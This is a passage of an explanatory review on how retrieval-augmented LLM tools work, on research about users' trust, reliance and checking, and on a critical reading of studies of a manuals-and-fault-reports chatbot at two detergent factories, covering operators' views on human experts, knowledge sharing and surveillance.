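# How scientists and factory workers use AI retrieval tools: trust, checking and the value of human experts

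## How retrieval tools work and what trust, reliance and checking mean

A retrieval tool is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and answers it from a collection of documents. It uses a large language model (LLM) to write the answer. An LLM, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Factories use retrieval tools to search machine manuals, work instructions and reports of past faults, and research organisations use them to search papers, logbooks and internal procedures. A technician with a stopped machine can type one sentence instead of leafing through several hundred pages. But LLMs sometimes produce hallucinations, which are statements that neither the sources nor the facts support, and wrong answers read as fluently as right ones. The user therefore has to decide whether to act on the answer, open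 the source or ask a colleague who knows the machine.

### Retrieval-augmented generation, step by step

An LLM by itself answers from what it learned in training, which stops at some date and does not include a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step before the LLM writes its answer. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) describe how this works, based on three of their own systems, in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*.

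Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into chunks, passages of perhaps a few paragraphs. An embedding model, a separate program from the LLM, converts each chunk into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, and passages with similar meanings lie close together. A database stores each chunk with its vector.

When a question comes in, the embedding model converts it into a vector too. The database compares this vector with the stored ones, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. It then returns the k nearest chunks, where k is a number the engineers choose. Many systems re-rank these chunks with another model and drop the weakest. The software pastes the rest into the prompt (the text the LLM receives), along with the question and usually an instruction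 to answer only from those chunks. The LLM writes its answer, and the screen lists the sources. The chatbot that Kernan Freire, Wang and colleagues built for a detergent factory works this way (*Knowledge Sharing in Manufacturing using Large Language Models*, 2024).

The basic procedure does not test whether the documents contain the answer. A plain search returns the k chunks most similar to the query, even when none of them is very similar to it.

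### Where errors enter

Suppose a technician asks how often to change the filter on a certain pump. The pump's manual may be missing from the collection, or the collection may hold an old edition with an interval that the manufacturer has since shortened. When no document covers a question, the tool should ideally reply that it has none, but Barnett and colleagues found that it can answer anyway if the question is close in subject to the documents. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. They asked their system how much money a company had raised in December 2018. The documents didn't include this information, but the system answered that the company had raised none.

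In other cases, the documents contain the answer but the search misses it. Leung and colleagues asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage that gave the reason said only "the country", because the name was in a different chunk, and the search ranked the passage too low. Sometimes the LLM receives the right passage but misreports it. When the system was asked what sentences two defendants had received, it gave one man's sentence correctly but said that the other had a right to appeal, instead of giving his sentence.

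This system answered 27% of questions incorrectly on one English test set and 25% on another. An automatic classifier attributed only 34 of 832 wrong answers to outright fabrication, which is what most people mean by hallucination. But the classifier agreed with human judges about which stage had failed only 58% of the time, so the 377 errors that the researchers confirmed and sorted by hand are a more reliable guide. About three quarters of those errors began before the LLM started writing its answer. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) reports a similar figure for a different system, in which failed retrieval caused 149 of 200 wrong answers.

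These rates don't carry over to any particular factory. Leung and colleagues deliberately left their system untuned, and when they split the text at sentence boundaries and retrieved more chunks, the 832 errors fell to 534. They also didn't count faults in the documents themselves, and a plant with twenty years of manuals has plenty of those. Retrieving more text helps only up to a point. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that, in its tests, retrieving more passages kept raising the odds that the right one was in the prompt, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then declined.

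Which check will find an error depends on where the error came from. A user who opens the cited passage can see whether the tool misreported it. But reading the passage won't show that a manual is outdated, because the answer matches the manual, or that the search missed a better passage.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's belief that the tool's answers are correct, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with an answer, whether accepting it, editing it or acting on it. The distinction comes from Lee and See's work on automation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) summarises that work as defining trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour.

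People's trust in a tool doesn't always match their reliance on it. A chemist may think a tool is nearly always right and still read the original safety sheet because the laboratory's rules require it. A night-shift operator whose production line has stopped may follow an answer she only half believes because she has nobody to phone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among the factors besides trust that affect whether people rely on a system. A researcher who uses only a trust questionnaire can therefore predict behaviour wrongly, a point that *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) makes about studies of AI explanations.

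Overreliance means accepting or acting on a wrong answer, as when the technician sets the filter interval from the old manual. Underreliance means failing to accept or act on a correct one, as when he spends an hour on the phone to the manufacturer for a number the tool had given him correctly. Neither has much to do with how often someone uses the tool. A user who accepts everything from a very accurate system will get good results, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does not count this as appropriate reliance, which requires telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

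Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the tool's actual accuracy on the task at hand. A tool might be excellent at part numbers but poor at diagnosing a vibration, so a single level of trust would be wrong for at least one of those tasks. People do seem to adjust their trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar tools. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70 to 80% when the information had to be correct. The stakes do not change the tool's accuracy, so the respondent was probably describing a decision about when to check.

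Checking, or verification, means comparing an answer with a source, another tool, one's own knowledge or a colleague's. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could search the web freely. Some checked regardless of the question, and others never did. Participants' general trust in chatbots predicted checking better than any feature of the answer did. However, the researchers measured this trust after the task, so participants' experience with the six answers may have affected it.

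### How well people judge an LLM's accuracy

To be well calibrated, people need some sense of when an answer is wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Each participant saw 40 questions with an LLM's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for exam questions and a small version of GPT-4o for trivia.

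People overestimated the models and were poor at telling good answers from bad. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher about 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers were higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that was missing from the explanations. Participants who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic did not do detectably better.

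In a second round, the researchers varied the explanations. Long ones, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones did, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of the model's confidence level. The extra words did not help anyone spot errors. This fits the argument in *Why we believe chatbots* that trust depends on how polished an answer is rather than how accurate it is.

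The size of the overestimate deserves little weight. The researchers picked questions to cover every level of model confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time, and anyone who expected the accuracy they saw in ordinary use would have overestimated it. Most participants were also not experts in the subjects, and the models are several generations old. The effect of explanation length is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because the same questions appeared with explanations of every length.

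A smaller experiment with newer answers, *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), showed 24 professionals 15 pieces of reasoning from GPT-5, seven of them with planted errors. Even at medium length, where participants did best, they caught only 54% of the flawed pieces by the researchers' statistical estimate, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. Because only seven flawed pieces were split among the three lengths, the advantage of medium length may just reflect which questions happened to be easy.

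### When a check pays

Nobody can check everything, and a person who skips a check may be making a sensible choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats the matter as one of costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check catches the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of checking.

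To illustrate with invented figures, let p be 5%, d 0.8 and c five minutes. If a wrong answer would waste 90 minutes, the check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 90 = 3.6 minutes on average, less than the five it takes, so the user should skip it. If a wrong answer would ruin a batch and waste 1,000 minutes, the check saves 40 minutes on average and is well worth making. But a user who believes the tool errs only 0.5% of the time would calculate a saving of just 4 minutes for the ruined batch. She would skip the check and lose 35 minutes on average each time. Calibration matters for behaviour because her only mistake is her estimate of p.

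The term d matters as much as p. If the manual is outdated, rereading the cited page has a d close to zero, so that check isn't worthwhile however high the stakes are. Calling the manufacturer takes more effort but would find the error.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out a fuller version in which the user also chooses how long to check, and each further minute is less likely to reveal an error. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it is missed. Checking then saves time on average if the tool is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. Above that threshold, a user who correctly judges the tool's error rate spends less time checking a more accurate tool, so the work goes faster, but the same share of errors remains in the finished work. Below it, checking is no longer worth the time, and further gains in accuracy do reduce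 the errors that remain.

In the same model, when a tool is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a user who thinks it ten times more reliable than it is finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but 33.5 minutes are lost overall once someone has dealt with the errors. With tenfold distrust, only 7 minutes are lost. A study that measured only users' time would therefore make the overtrusting user look more productive. These results are theoretical, and Lijo's only experiment used an AI reviewer in place of people. When told that the drafts contained a tenth of their true number of errors, the reviewer checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts, rather than none.

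The technician also has to spend time checking, while the plant bears the loss if a batch is ruined. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a formal model to show that workers can rationally check less than their employer would want, without any bias or laziness, when the burdens of checking and of errors are different for them than for the institution.

### Knowledge that no document holds

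Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced operator may hear that a bearing is failing, or feel that a valve is seating badly, without being able to explain how they can tell. A document search can return only what somebody has written down. If nobody has described the sound of a failing bearing, the search will return the closest match, perhaps the manual's page on lubrication.

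Much of what experts know is unwritten but not tacit in this sense. They could explain that a certain machine jams in humid weather, but nobody has asked them to. A factory can collect such knowledge. The detergent plant's system takes in workers' fault reports because the manuals do not cover every problem on the line, though one user complained of the time lost searching for a problem that nobody had ever reported. Tacit knowledge, such as the sound of the bearing, is harder to collect. It passes from one person to another mainly when they work side by side, which gives people a reason to want a human expert however accurate the tool becomes.

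### What different kinds of study can establish

Interviews and open-ended surveys reveal people's reasons, as well as situations that a researcher would not have thought to test. They are a poor guide to how often people check, because respondents rely on memory and most want to seem careful. The questions can also change the answers. Two of Ryser and colleagues' respondents had apparently not known about hallucinations and seem to have lost their trust when they saw the example in the questionnaire. The researchers recruited through their own university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so their percentages describe that group and not workers in general.

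In a think-aloud session, a participant says what she is thinking as she works while a researcher watches. This shows what she looks at, in what order, and what makes her stop and open a source. Talking slows her down, so the timings are unreliable, and being watched may make her more careful than usual. These studies usually involve only a handful of people, so they can show that a habit exists but not how common it is.

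A controlled experiment randomly assigns people or tasks to different conditions, such as with and without the tool, so it can show that the tool caused a difference. But the tasks are artificial. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants could earn an extra £0.10 a question, which makes L in the checking formula tiny. Someone who skipped a check there might well make it before opening a pressurised line. Experiments also measure average effects much better than effects on individual tasks. Lijo reanalysed a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced programmers using early-2025 tools took longer with AI than without. The slowdown over the same 246 tasks was 19% or 24%, depending on the type of average used, and AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of them.

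In any study design, a record of what people did is better evidence than their own account of it. Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that recorded every page they opened, because earlier work had relied on asking people whether they had looked anything up. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used both logs and participants' own reports. However, a log shows only that someone opened a page, not whether they read it.

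## A detergent factory's manuals chatbot: nine users and a test of seven models

At a detergent factory in Europe, operators run production lines that can switch between more than a hundred products, and they deal with many faults themselves. The information they need is in machine manuals, work instructions and colleagues' accounts of earlier problems. Kernan Freire and colleagues, a team led from Delft University of Technology, built a chatbot to search all of these and had nine people at the factory try it. They also tested how well seven LLMs answered questions using factory documents. The journal version of the study is *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools* (2024). The chatbot was the last of four assistants the researchers tried in a longer project.

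### The chatbot and its two collections

The chatbot works on chunks of about 400 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process), or roughly 300 English words. Its first collection of documents contains manuals on machine operation, safety and quality, which the factory's managers supplied. Its second contains workers' fault reports.

When someone types or speaks a question, the program searches each collection and sends the LLM two prompts, one with passages from the manuals and one with passages from the reports. The researchers kept the two apart to avoid confusing users. The separation also helps users check an answer, because an official instruction may be out of date and a colleague's fix may have worked for only one product.

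The screen shows the passages below the answer. The prompt includes an instruction not to respond if the passages contain nothing relevant, but an LLM can answer anyway, as Barnett and colleagues found with their own systems.

To add a report, an operator fills in a form based on the "five whys", a method of tracing a fault to its root cause by repeatedly asking "why?". An operator might write that the line stopped because the canisters were underweight, that they were underweight because the filler was foaming, and that it foamed because the line was running too fast for that detergent. A "check" button sends the report to the LLM, which looks for faulty reasoning and contradictions with earlier reports. The operator can then revise the report or submit it unchanged. Either way, an expert operator reviews it before it enters the collection, so although the chatbot saves experts time, it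 also takes up some of it.

This review matters because an LLM may accept a wrong report as true. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of Korean manufacturing knowledge that measured whether models kept to their own judgement when given false information. The model A.X K2 scored 67.8% when a user insisted on a wrong answer, but only 41.4% when the error was in a supplied document.

### Nine people and an online survey

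Four managers and five operators took part, three women and six men, all between 30 and 59 years old. They followed an online survey with no researcher present and spent 15 to 30 minutes on the test, according to a later paper on the whole project (Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, 2024, *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*).

The participants had three tasks. They asked the chatbot several questions about production problems or standard procedures, as an operator would. They filled in a "yellow tag" (the factory's form for analysing a fault) for a recent problem and had the LLM check the form's logic. They also uploaded new documents. The journal version lists four tasks because it counts the logic check separately. Participants commented after each task and then answered open questions about benefits, risks and what might keep people from using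 the chatbot.

People may write more frankly when they aren't being watched, but nobody could ask these users what they meant. One operator said that questions had to be "too specific to have a reliable answer". He may have meant that he had to word his questions very precisely, or that the chatbot failed on specific questions.

The researchers sorted the answers into six themes drawn from the comments themselves: usability, access to information, efficiency, adoption, safety, and traditional versus novel ways of working.

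One manager found the chatbot easy to use and an operator wrote that it worked well, but another manager wanted it to include more instructions and detail. Comments on adoption were mostly about other people. Managers thought operators would need training and everyone would have to accept the system, and an operator doubted his older colleagues would use it.

On access to information, one manager called the list of source documents excellent, and another wanted to open the complete documents as PDFs. A 400-token passage may begin halfway through a procedure, leave out a warning from the page before, or not show which edition of the manual it came from. A user with the complete document could look for these things. The researchers do not report whether any participant read a passage to check an answer, so we can learn little from the study about how people used the sources they had.

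The safety theme comes mainly from one manager, who wrote that inadequate answers put safety at risk. The researchers attributed this worry to "users" in the preprint but to a manager in the journal version, where they added that a hallucinated answer could be dangerous in a factory that processes chemicals. An operator made the related point that the system could help him if its information was current and specific. *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?* (Rossi, Filomeno and colleagues, 2026), a later study of retrieval from industrial troubleshooting manuals, supports this caution. The researchers concluded that retrieval can help operators react promptly to a failure, but that someone needs to cross-check the recommendations before acting on them.

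### Speed and the colleague nearby

Comments on speed were mixed, and most of those the researchers quote came from one manager. He wrote that the chatbot responded quickly and that some small tasks went faster, but he complained of time wasted looking for solutions to problems nobody had recorded. An operator named speed in solving problems as an advantage.

Another operator preferred to ask a person: "It's faster and easier to ask an expert colleague working near me". A third operator thought operators might benefit more from traditional information retrieval systems.

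These opinions are compatible, because the time saved depends on how far away the expert is and how often the records contain the answer. Suppose that trying the chatbot takes t minutes, getting an answer from a person takes h minutes, and the chatbot has the answer with probability q. Someone who tries the chatbot first, and asks a person only if it fails, spends t + (1 − q) × h minutes on average. This is less than h when

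q × h > t

As a made-up example, suppose the chatbot takes two minutes and has the answer 60% of the time. If an expert at the next machine can explain the fix in one minute, trying the chatbot first raises the average time from one minute to 2.4. If the expert needs 30 minutes to arrive, it cuts the average from 30 minutes to 14. These averages hold only if the user can tell when the chatbot has failed. A wrong answer that looks right could waste far more than two minutes.

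Kernan Freire and colleagues respond similarly to the preference for experts. They write that they designed the chatbot for times when no expert is present or when the expert does not know or remember the solution, not to replace conversations between people. Their example is the night shift at this factory, when a single operator runs a production line and has few people to ask.

This is a sensible use for the chatbot, but wrong answers are hardest to catch when an operator works alone and cannot ask the person at the next machine whether an instruction looks right. Kernan Freire, He and colleagues suggest that an experienced operator might spot a hallucination by intuition where a novice would not. If so, novices, who most need the chatbot at night, are also the least able to judge its answers. The researchers did not compare shifts or levels of experience, so this remains a guess.

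### How much the user study supports

In the abstract, the researchers report a preference for learning from a human expert when one is available, and a heading in their discussion reads "The tool is beneficial but inferior to human experts". The evidence is thin. One operator said that asking a nearby colleague was faster and easier. In the later paper, Kernan Freire, He and colleagues report a similar concern from a manager, who thought the system might be slower, less effective and less comprehensive than expert staff. The comment about traditional information retrieval systems adds no support, because it doesn't compare the tool with a human expert.

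*LLM-Powered Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing among Factory Operators* (Kernan Freire, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that includes the study, makes the stronger claim that some operators considered human help more efficient and accurate. The operator quoted above mentioned only speed and ease. Nobody gave the same questions to the chatbot and to an expert, so the study cannot show which gives better answers. But at least one or two of the nine people had a practical reason to ask a colleague first.

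The evidence on speed has the same weakness, because nobody timed how long participants took to find information with or without the chatbot. The researchers also do not report how many of its answers were right. Participants asked about real problems from their work, but they did not have to fix anything with the answers. The factory's management considered a trial by operators on a running line too risky. Participants were therefore under no time pressure. Such pressure might have made them value a fast answer more or check less.

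Kernan Freire writes in the dissertation that the study demonstrated the system's usability and effectiveness. The comments give some support for usability, but to show effectiveness, the researchers would have needed to measure something like repair times or correct answers. Kernan Freire concedes in the closing chapter that the assessments of the final designs were largely qualitative, which made it hard to measure the designs' impact or compare them with other solutions.

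### Twenty questions for seven models

The test of LLMs, by contrast, produced numerical results, though newer models have long since replaced all seven. The researchers wrote 20 questions, half based on manuals and standard procedures and half on operators' free-text descriptions of faults. An easy question was at what temperature a certain grease needs renewing. A hard one was what to do if the central turntable is overloaded, because the answer depends on several factors that the source does not explain clearly.

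One person scored all the answers for factuality, completeness and hallucination. A factual answer agrees with the source material, and a complete answer includes everything relevant in it. A hallucinated answer reads well but is not based on the material, so a low hallucination score is better.

An answer could earn one point, half a point or nothing on each measure. Suppose the procedure for an overloaded turntable has five steps. An answer that gives four of them correctly is slightly incomplete, so it earns half a point for completeness. An answer with only one step would earn nothing. The researchers converted the total over 20 questions to a score out of 100, so half a point adds 2.5 to the score.

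If a model declined to answer, it received zero for factuality and completeness, and the researchers left that question out of its hallucination score:

hallucination score = points ÷ (20 − unanswered questions) × 100

Guanaco 33B's score of 65.6, for example, fits 10.5 points over 16 answered questions, which would mean that it declined four.

| Model | Average words | Factuality | Completeness | Hallucination (lower is better) |
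|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69 | 97.5 | 95 | 0 |
| StableBeluga2 | 58 | 95 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 128 | 77.5 | 82.5 | 13 |
| Guanaco 65B | 131 | 55 | 39.5 | 65 |
| Guanaco 33B | 190 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 65.6 |

(Guanaco 65B's 39.5 for completeness is probably a misprint, since the scoring rule allows only multiples of 2.5.)

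The two GPT models came from OpenAI and ran on its servers. The other five were open models, which a company can run on its own computers. Kernan Freire and colleagues thought this made open models attractive to factories with confidential documents, because the best ones scored nearly as well as GPT-4. The researchers included the older Guanaco models to show how much open models had improved within about a year.

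GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by one and a half points out of 20 for factuality and one point for completeness. A second scorer, or a few different questions, could have changed the order of the top four. GPT-4's zero for hallucination is weak evidence that it rarely hallucinates, because a model that hallucinated on 14% of such questions would still answer 20 of them without hallucinating about 5% of the time. All the models received the same prompt, which may have suited some better than others, and the researchers could not control Llama 2's settings because they used a public demonstration of it. These problems probably do not explain why the Guanaco models did so much worse than the top four.

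The weaker models also tended to write longer answers. Guanaco 33B used 190 words on average, nearly three times as many as GPT-4. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. If the same holds for factory operators, they might have trusted the worst of these models too much.

### What the scores leave out

Even with GPT-4, an operator could not expect a correct answer 97.5% of the time. All three measures compare the answer with the source material, so a model that repeated an outdated maintenance interval from that material would get full marks for factuality. The test also covered only how an LLM uses relevant material it has been given. It left out the earlier stages, to which Leung and colleagues traced most of the errors they classified.

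The researchers based all 20 questions on the source material, so the test could not show whether a model would refuse to answer when the material did not cover a question. Two of the three measures penalized a refusal as heavily as a wrong answer, which is fair when the material contains the answer. But people on a production line also ask about faults that nobody has recorded, as the manager's complaint about wasted time shows, and a refusal is the right response to those questions.

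The manufacturing test in *A.X K2 Technical Report* does include questions without an answer, and it also penalises needless refusals. A.X K2 scored 61.1% on this part, 6.9 points ahead of the next model. The model's developers designed the test, and its questions and scoring differ from those used in 2024, so this figure isn't comparable with the 2024 results. But it suggests that declining to answer at the right times was still difficult for the models in that comparison well after 2024.

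### The model behind the chatbot

In the later paper, Kernan Freire, He and colleagues state that the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3.5, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. Kernan Freire names the same version in the dissertation. The later paper and the earlier article describe the same group of four managers and five operators, and several of the comments match word for word. Kernan Freire and colleagues did not name the LLM these nine participants used in the earlier article, and a reader could easily assume that it was GPT-4, which they present there as the best model for the system.

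GPT-3.5's scores of 90 for factuality, 90 for completeness and 5 for hallucination are therefore a better guide than GPT-4's to what the participants saw. They are still only rough, because the two versions of GPT-3.5 may have differed and the participants asked their own questions.

A newer model might resolve some complaints, such as the one about overly specific questions. It could also save time by reporting sooner that the records don't contain an answer. But it could not retrieve a fault report that nobody had written, and an operator with an expert at the next machine might still find it quicker to ask the expert.

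## Two years of assistants in two factories: what workers said about sharing knowledge

A chatbot can find the fix for a foaming filler only if somebody has written it down. Whether operators write down what they know depends on how long it takes, who will read it and what they get in return. Kernan Freire and colleagues studied this at two detergent factories, where they tested four assistants with operators and managers over about two years. The last of the four was the chatbot that searches manuals and fault reports.

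One factory is in Enschede in the Netherlands and the other is near Milan, according to Kernan Freire. Both run three eight-hour shifts a day, typically with two operators to a line. Managers started the project after noticing that some shifts performed much better than others and that operators often departed from standard procedures. They hoped an assistant would spread good practice and shorten training.

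### Four assistants

In May 2021, a researcher played the assistant while six operators wore Bluetooth headsets at the production line and described how they had solved problems. The researcher followed a script that imitated the software of the time and asked for details such as the symptoms, machine part, cause and solution. When an operator said "it" without naming the part, the researcher asked again. Factory noise interfered with the conversations, the headsets became uncomfortable, and the operators needed the exchanges to be shorter.

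The researchers made the next assistant text-only. It took data from a simulated production line and offered likely error codes and machine parts as buttons, so that users had less to type. In three focus groups, 11 operators and managers watched videos, carried out eight tasks with the assistant and wrote comments on sticky notes. The tasks included asking for help with a foaming filler, but none required participants to act on the assistant's answers.

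The next assistant ran on a phone, accepted speech as well as text, and received live data from a real production line. It could graph a shift's output, recommend raising or lowering the line's speed, and use GPT-3.5 to answer questions based on problems that operators had recorded. Five operators could use it at the line however they wanted, while three managers worked through five tasks with it in an office.

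*Harnessing Large Language Models for Cognitive Assistants in Factories* (Kernan Freire, Foosherian and colleagues, 2023) describes the first use of GPT-3.5 in the assistants. Each prompt for the detergent factory's assistant included 2,000 words of past fault descriptions, covering about 30 faults. Representatives of that factory and of a textile factory with its own assistant were impressed by how accurate the answers were. They sometimes got generic advice, usually when the prompt had little on the topic. They also feared that confidential information would reach competitors. Most had assumed that OpenAI trained its models on everything the factory sent, which the service the researchers used did not do by default. Even after learning that, many hesitated to trust another company with their data.

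In addition to the online survey, which nine people answered, three operators and a manager at the other factory tried the final chatbot beside a production line and talked to a researcher.

| Assistant | Participants | Comments analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher speaking over a headset | 6 operators | 18 |
| Text assistant with a simulated line | 11 operators and managers | 55 |
| Phone assistant with live data and GPT-3.5 | 5 operators, 3 managers | 60 |
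| Chatbot over manuals and fault reports | 8 operators, 5 managers | 118 |

### What 251 comments can support

The 251 comments came from interviews, survey answers, sticky notes and the researchers' own notes. The researchers split statements that made several points into separate comments. Two coders then sorted the comments into six themes the team had chosen in advance, such as "Privacy, Safety, and Ethics". The coders independently looked for subthemes within these themes, then settled their differences by discussion and ended up with 20. A comment could belong to several subthemes.

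The analysis by Kernan Freire and colleagues covers at most 34 different people, although they describe it as covering 40 operators and managers. Their list of participants has 40 entries, but six are for people who had already taken part in an earlier phase, including one manager who joined all four phases. An exact count isn't possible because the list and the text disagree. For example, the list has four operators in the headset test, but the text has six.

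The nine survey participants also supplied the comments in *Knowledge sharing in manufacturing using LLM-powered tools*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. For example, both report the same manager's worry about unsafe answers.

The project lasted two years, but nobody used any of the assistants for long during normal work, and most tests lasted half an hour or less. Participants were therefore mostly predicting when they described the assistants' benefits. Their comments on the factories' existing reporting systems deserve more weight because they come from years of working with those systems.

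### Finding old solutions

Nine participants called the assistants, or some of their functions, useful for solving problems. One operator liked being able to look back: "What did we do last time with the same problem?" A manager estimated that a few hours were lost every week on problems that somebody had already solved. An operator estimated about half an hour a day per line, or three and a half hours over a seven-day week. The two estimates roughly agree, but nobody measured the lost time or how much of it an assistant would have saved.

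The assistants could also be slow. Operators sometimes waited 30 seconds for a response or got no help at all because Wi-Fi and mobile reception in the factory were unreliable, a problem that a better language model would not have fixed.

Many participants expected novices to benefit most. They disagreed about whether training would become shorter. One operator thought it would, while another expected novices to need as much training as before but to become more independent.

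Opinions also depended on the kind of knowledge being shared. Operators and managers agreed that solutions to faults were worth sharing, but disagreed about whether to share advice on tuning the machines for higher speed. One experienced operator said, "We always adjust to the specific product characteristics and line conditions." Another wanted to know whether colleagues had managed to run a product faster, and how. The best settings depend on factors such as room temperature and variations in the raw materials, so last week's settings may be wrong today. The researchers eventually concentrated on faults.

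Faults often come with an error code, which gives a search something definite to match. One operator thought saving the code and a short description would be enough, but a colleague pointed out that some faults have no code.

### Asking a colleague instead

The procedure in both factories is for operators on the line to try to solve a problem themselves, then call a more experienced operator, a shift lead or technical services. Kernan Freire and colleagues suggest that operators could consult an assistant before calling, since the people they call are usually busy.

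Focus group participants thought this might leave things out, because mechanical problems can be hard to describe and two people may describe the same fault in quite different words. A colleague who walks over to the machine can look at it, listen to it, and ask about something the novice did not think to mention. The researchers concede that an assistant may also reduce the face-to-face contact through which workers pass on tacit knowledge, and may make solving problems less satisfying, but they did not measure either effect.

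They write in their discussion that several operators preferred to learn from other operators, but their results don't support this any better than the earlier article's results did.

The researchers meant the assistants to capture only what people can readily put into words, not tacit knowledge in the strict sense. Management had hoped for more, and one manager praised the final chatbot for passing tacit knowledge between teams, though he probably meant knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, one operator got a stopped filling machine moving again by pouring water over a canister, a trick that was easy to explain but not in the manuals.

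### Writing it down, approving it and keeping it current

The factory where the project began already had a system for reporting problems, but operators often didn't use it. A manager complained that the reports were too poor to give an overview. When researchers asked operators why they didn't use the system, they often said it was unreliable. The factory had also bought tablets for documentation seven years earlier, but nobody had adopted them. One operator said that the current work instructions dated from 2003 or 2004 and were still in Excel. Keeping such systems up to date, he said, "takes so many man-hours, and you just don't have those".

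The difficulty is partly one of who pays and who benefits. Suppose a report takes w minutes to write and r minutes to review, and saves s minutes each time somebody uses it. If people use it n times before it goes out of date, it saves the factory time when

n × s > w + r

In an invented example, a report takes ten minutes to write and five to review, and saves 15 minutes each time someone uses it. Five uses save 75 minutes for 15 minutes of work. But the operator who wrote the report lost ten minutes in the middle of a busy shift, already knows the fix, and may not be on shift for any of the five uses. If an engineer modifies the machine the following week, the report may never be used, and the collection now contains a fix that no longer works.

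Adding knowledge to the assistant is least rewarding at the start, when a search returns little. Focus-group participants worried that the assistant would give poor recommendations if it was "only half full of knowledge". Operators wanted to enter as little as possible, while managers wanted detailed reports. Expert operators who already trained novices as part of their job were the most willing to contribute.

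Managers required experts to review every new entry, which takes up the time of the people everyone else already calls for help. The final chatbot's automatic check may save them some work, but it can't show whether the repair lasted.

The researchers had also promised operators anonymity, so reports did not include the writer's name. Readers could not judge a fix by the writer's experience or phone the writer to ask about it. Names would make checking easier, but they would also let managers see who reports problems and who does not, and readers might favour a respected colleague's fix over a better one.

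### Cameras and production figures

To give the text and phone assistants more information about what an operator was doing, the researchers installed cameras along a production line. Software reduced each person to an anonymous skeleton of 18 points, and factory employees had no access to the data. The workers' council approved the system, as did every operator the researchers spoke to. But one operator refused to take part in the research because the tracking made him uncomfortable, and somebody put a sticker over a camera. Although management pressed them to repair the system and carry on, the researchers took the sticker as a refusal and switched the tracking off.

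One operator, however, had no problem with cameras and wanted enough to cover the whole line. Three operators and a manager who tried the final chatbot said they had no privacy concerns, but that chatbot did not use cameras, so we can infer little from their answers about how people would feel if it did.

Operators may not feel free to object openly to something their managers want, so the interviews are weaker evidence that they consented than the sticker is that they resisted. The researchers also admit that the workers' council took part only at the beginning, when many details were still vague.

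Operators had a similar concern about production records. The existing system measured speed badly and sometimes went offline, so when a manager asked why a shift had produced so little, operators could reply that the figures were inaccurate. More accurate data would have taken away this defence. According to Kernan Freire and colleagues, most operators worried about surveillance and unfair evaluation, but most would accept even sensitive data collection if managers could not see the results and operators benefited from it.

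### Two accounts of the same silence

Managers and operators explained the lack of shared knowledge differently. Managers saw operators standing idle, thought some were lazy, and suspected others of hiding what they knew to protect their position. Operators said the work left them no time to write reports, and some said they already shared enough. One said management had accused him of withholding knowledge when the two sides had just misunderstood each other about what the problem was. Several complained that management kept introducing tools without fully committing to them.

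The researchers did not try to establish who was right, and part of this account rests on their own impressions of the factories. They could usually talk to operators without a manager present, which makes the criticism of management more credible.

Upper management also hoped that an assistant would get every operator to follow a single best practice, while some operators preferred their own methods, at least for tuning. Operators were more willing to learn from one another when a serious fault stopped the line. The researchers recommend presenting an assistant as help for operators, so that experienced people don't feel that the company is extracting their knowledge.

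### Retiring workers and the German workshops

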